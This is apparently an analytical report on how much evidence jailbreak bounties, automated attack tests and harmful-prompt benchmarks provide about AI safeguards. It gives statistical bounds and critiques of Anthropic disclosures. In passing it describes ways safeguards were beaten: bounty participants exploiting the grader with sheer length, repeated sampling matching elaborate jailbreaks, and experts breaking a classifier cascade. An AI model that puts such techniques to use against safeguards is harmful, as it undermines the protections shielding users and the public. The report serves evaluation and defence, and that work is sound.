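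Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 that have both harmful and legitimate uses. It succeeded on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. From these counts, a reader can calculate with 95% confidence that the attacker would succeed on at most 3% of similar harmful questions. But the card doesn't give the number of attempts per question, so the reader can't tell whether it tried each one once or a thousand times.

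Anthropic's main conclusion is that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. It judges severity by how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak scores high on all four.

This conclusion concerns jailbreaks that are easy to find, so a modest search can support it. Suppose testers take 10 hours on average to find a particular jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour. A 74-hour search would then miss it 0.06% of the time. The miss rate rises to 48% if the average is 100 hours, and to 96% if it is 1,736 hours, the total effort that exposed one vulnerability in the production-grade classifier. Professional testers may well work faster than bounty participants, but a 74-hour search is still weak evidence about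 jailbreaks that are hard to find.

### Safeguards that change after the test

An attack result describes the version the testers attacked, and developers often change their safeguards later. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Internal and external testers had red-teamed the model's cyber safeguards for Anthropic.

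A jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and by 1 July Fable 5 was back with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This result covers one known technique, not attacks adapted to the new classifier.

Developers also loosen safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. The change may have reduced safety only slightly if nearly all the lost blocks were mistakes. But hours spent attacking the stricter version don't automatically count as evidence for the looser one. Developers should therefore disclose which version was attacked and say which results still apply after each change.

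### Three ways to make success rates incomparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing one developer's attack success rate with another's often makes no sense, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

The Generation Exploitation attack had a reported success rate of 89% on one model, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation could use 392 answers per request, while GCG had only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 answers will be harmful.

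Simply repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the model set to answer more randomly. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but most of the other methods scored below 60%.

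A high success rate may only show that the requests were harmless. The same 160 requests were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two.

**Judges.** Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

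tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks considerably safer, although only the judge's mistakes differ.

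Judging errors matter even more when successes are rare. Suppose 0.1% of attempts truly succeed, and the judge counts 90% of real successes (t) and 1% of failures (f) as successes. The measured success rate is then about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten apparent successes are mistakes.

Anthropic's tests had both kinds of error. In the 2025 bounty, many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grader, for example by earning points through sheer length. In the public demo, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic estimates that rerunning an improved grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. Even this small share matters, because a single submission can decide whether a claim that nobody succeeded is true.

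These problems also limit comparisons between Anthropic's disclosures. The 2025 bounty used ten questions about weapons and the later bounties used eight, while the Fable 5.1 tests mostly concerned cyberattacks. A system that withstood more hours of testing therefore isn't necessarily safer.

### What other disclosures leave out

Kaur did a preliminary review of nine disclosures about leading models, published between 2023 and May 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in the nine documents gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests. None of the documents reported how strongly the tests depended on each other. Without both counts, a reader can't calculate even a simple upper limit on the failure rate.

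A safety report can give exact counts and still omit the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters for deployment because users receive individual responses. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. If all the harmful responses came from the four flagged prompts, there were between 4 and 20 of them, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all responses.

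Developers also use standard sets of harmful prompts to show that a new model is safer than the last. Kaur calculated that eight widely used sets would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between 15% and 59% of the time, depending on the set. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model, but the largest set has 2,100. Developers who rely on these sets can therefore easily miss that a model has become safer or less safe.

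Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields for reporting a search that found nothing. It includes the trial unit, exact counts, the correlation between tests, and the attack's success rate on a reference model that is known to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none publish the success rate. Most of the form needs no new experiments. The hardest field to fill in is probably the attack's success rate against an acceptable model, because the evaluator first has to establish that some model is acceptable. When nobody can estimate that rate, Kaur suggests using an upper limit on it, which gives a cautious figure for the strength of the evidence.

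### The strongest claim that one disclosure supports

The production-grade classifier is a good test case because the disclosure about its testing is unusually detailed. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and sent 198,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions.

If every query were an independent trial, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 1 in 66,000, but an attacker's queries aren't independent.

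Hours are a better unit of search effort. If successes arrive at a constant rate, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours implies, with 95% confidence, that participants need at least 580 hours of combined effort on average to find one. A talented individual may need far fewer. The one high-risk vulnerability took its finder 30 hours, and the four attacks that got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions took an average of 27 hours.

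The best unit would be the participant, but the paper doesn't report how many people took part. If participants averaged 26 hours each, as in the 2025 bounty, there were about 67 of them. The chance that another similar participant would find a universal jailbreak would then be at most 4.4%, again with 95% confidence.

The earlier bounty also gives a rough idea of the search's power. Participants found four attacks that answered all eight questions in 695,000 queries to the last-generation system. If the production-grade system were equally weak, 198,000 queries should have exposed about 1.1 such attacks, and the chance of finding none would be 32%. Finding none therefore reduces the odds that the new system is as weak as the old one by a factor of about three at most. At the same rate, a 95% chance of finding at least one such attack would have required about 520,000 queries.

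The strongest claim the evidence supports is therefore that bounty participants need at least 580 hours of combined effort per universal jailbreak, on these eight questions and with 0.05% of real traffic refused. The claim doesn't cover experts with automated tools, who broke the two-stage cascade after participants in a larger bounty had failed to. It also depends on the estimate of hours and the assumption of a constant rate.

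A few more figures would have allowed a stronger claim.

| Missing figure | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of participants and hours spent by each | Limit the chance that the next attacker succeeds |
| Share of planted weaknesses found in this system | Calculate how much the failed search lowers the odds of a universal jailbreak |
| Success rate against an acceptable system | Check that the search can tell good systems from bad ones |
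| Outside experts' hours, tools and results | Extend the claim to more capable attackers |
| Rule for ending the test | Rule out a convenient stopping point |

Anthropic could probably supply the first and last of these from existing records. The planted weaknesses would require new work, but they would do the most to show whether 1,736 hours was enough.
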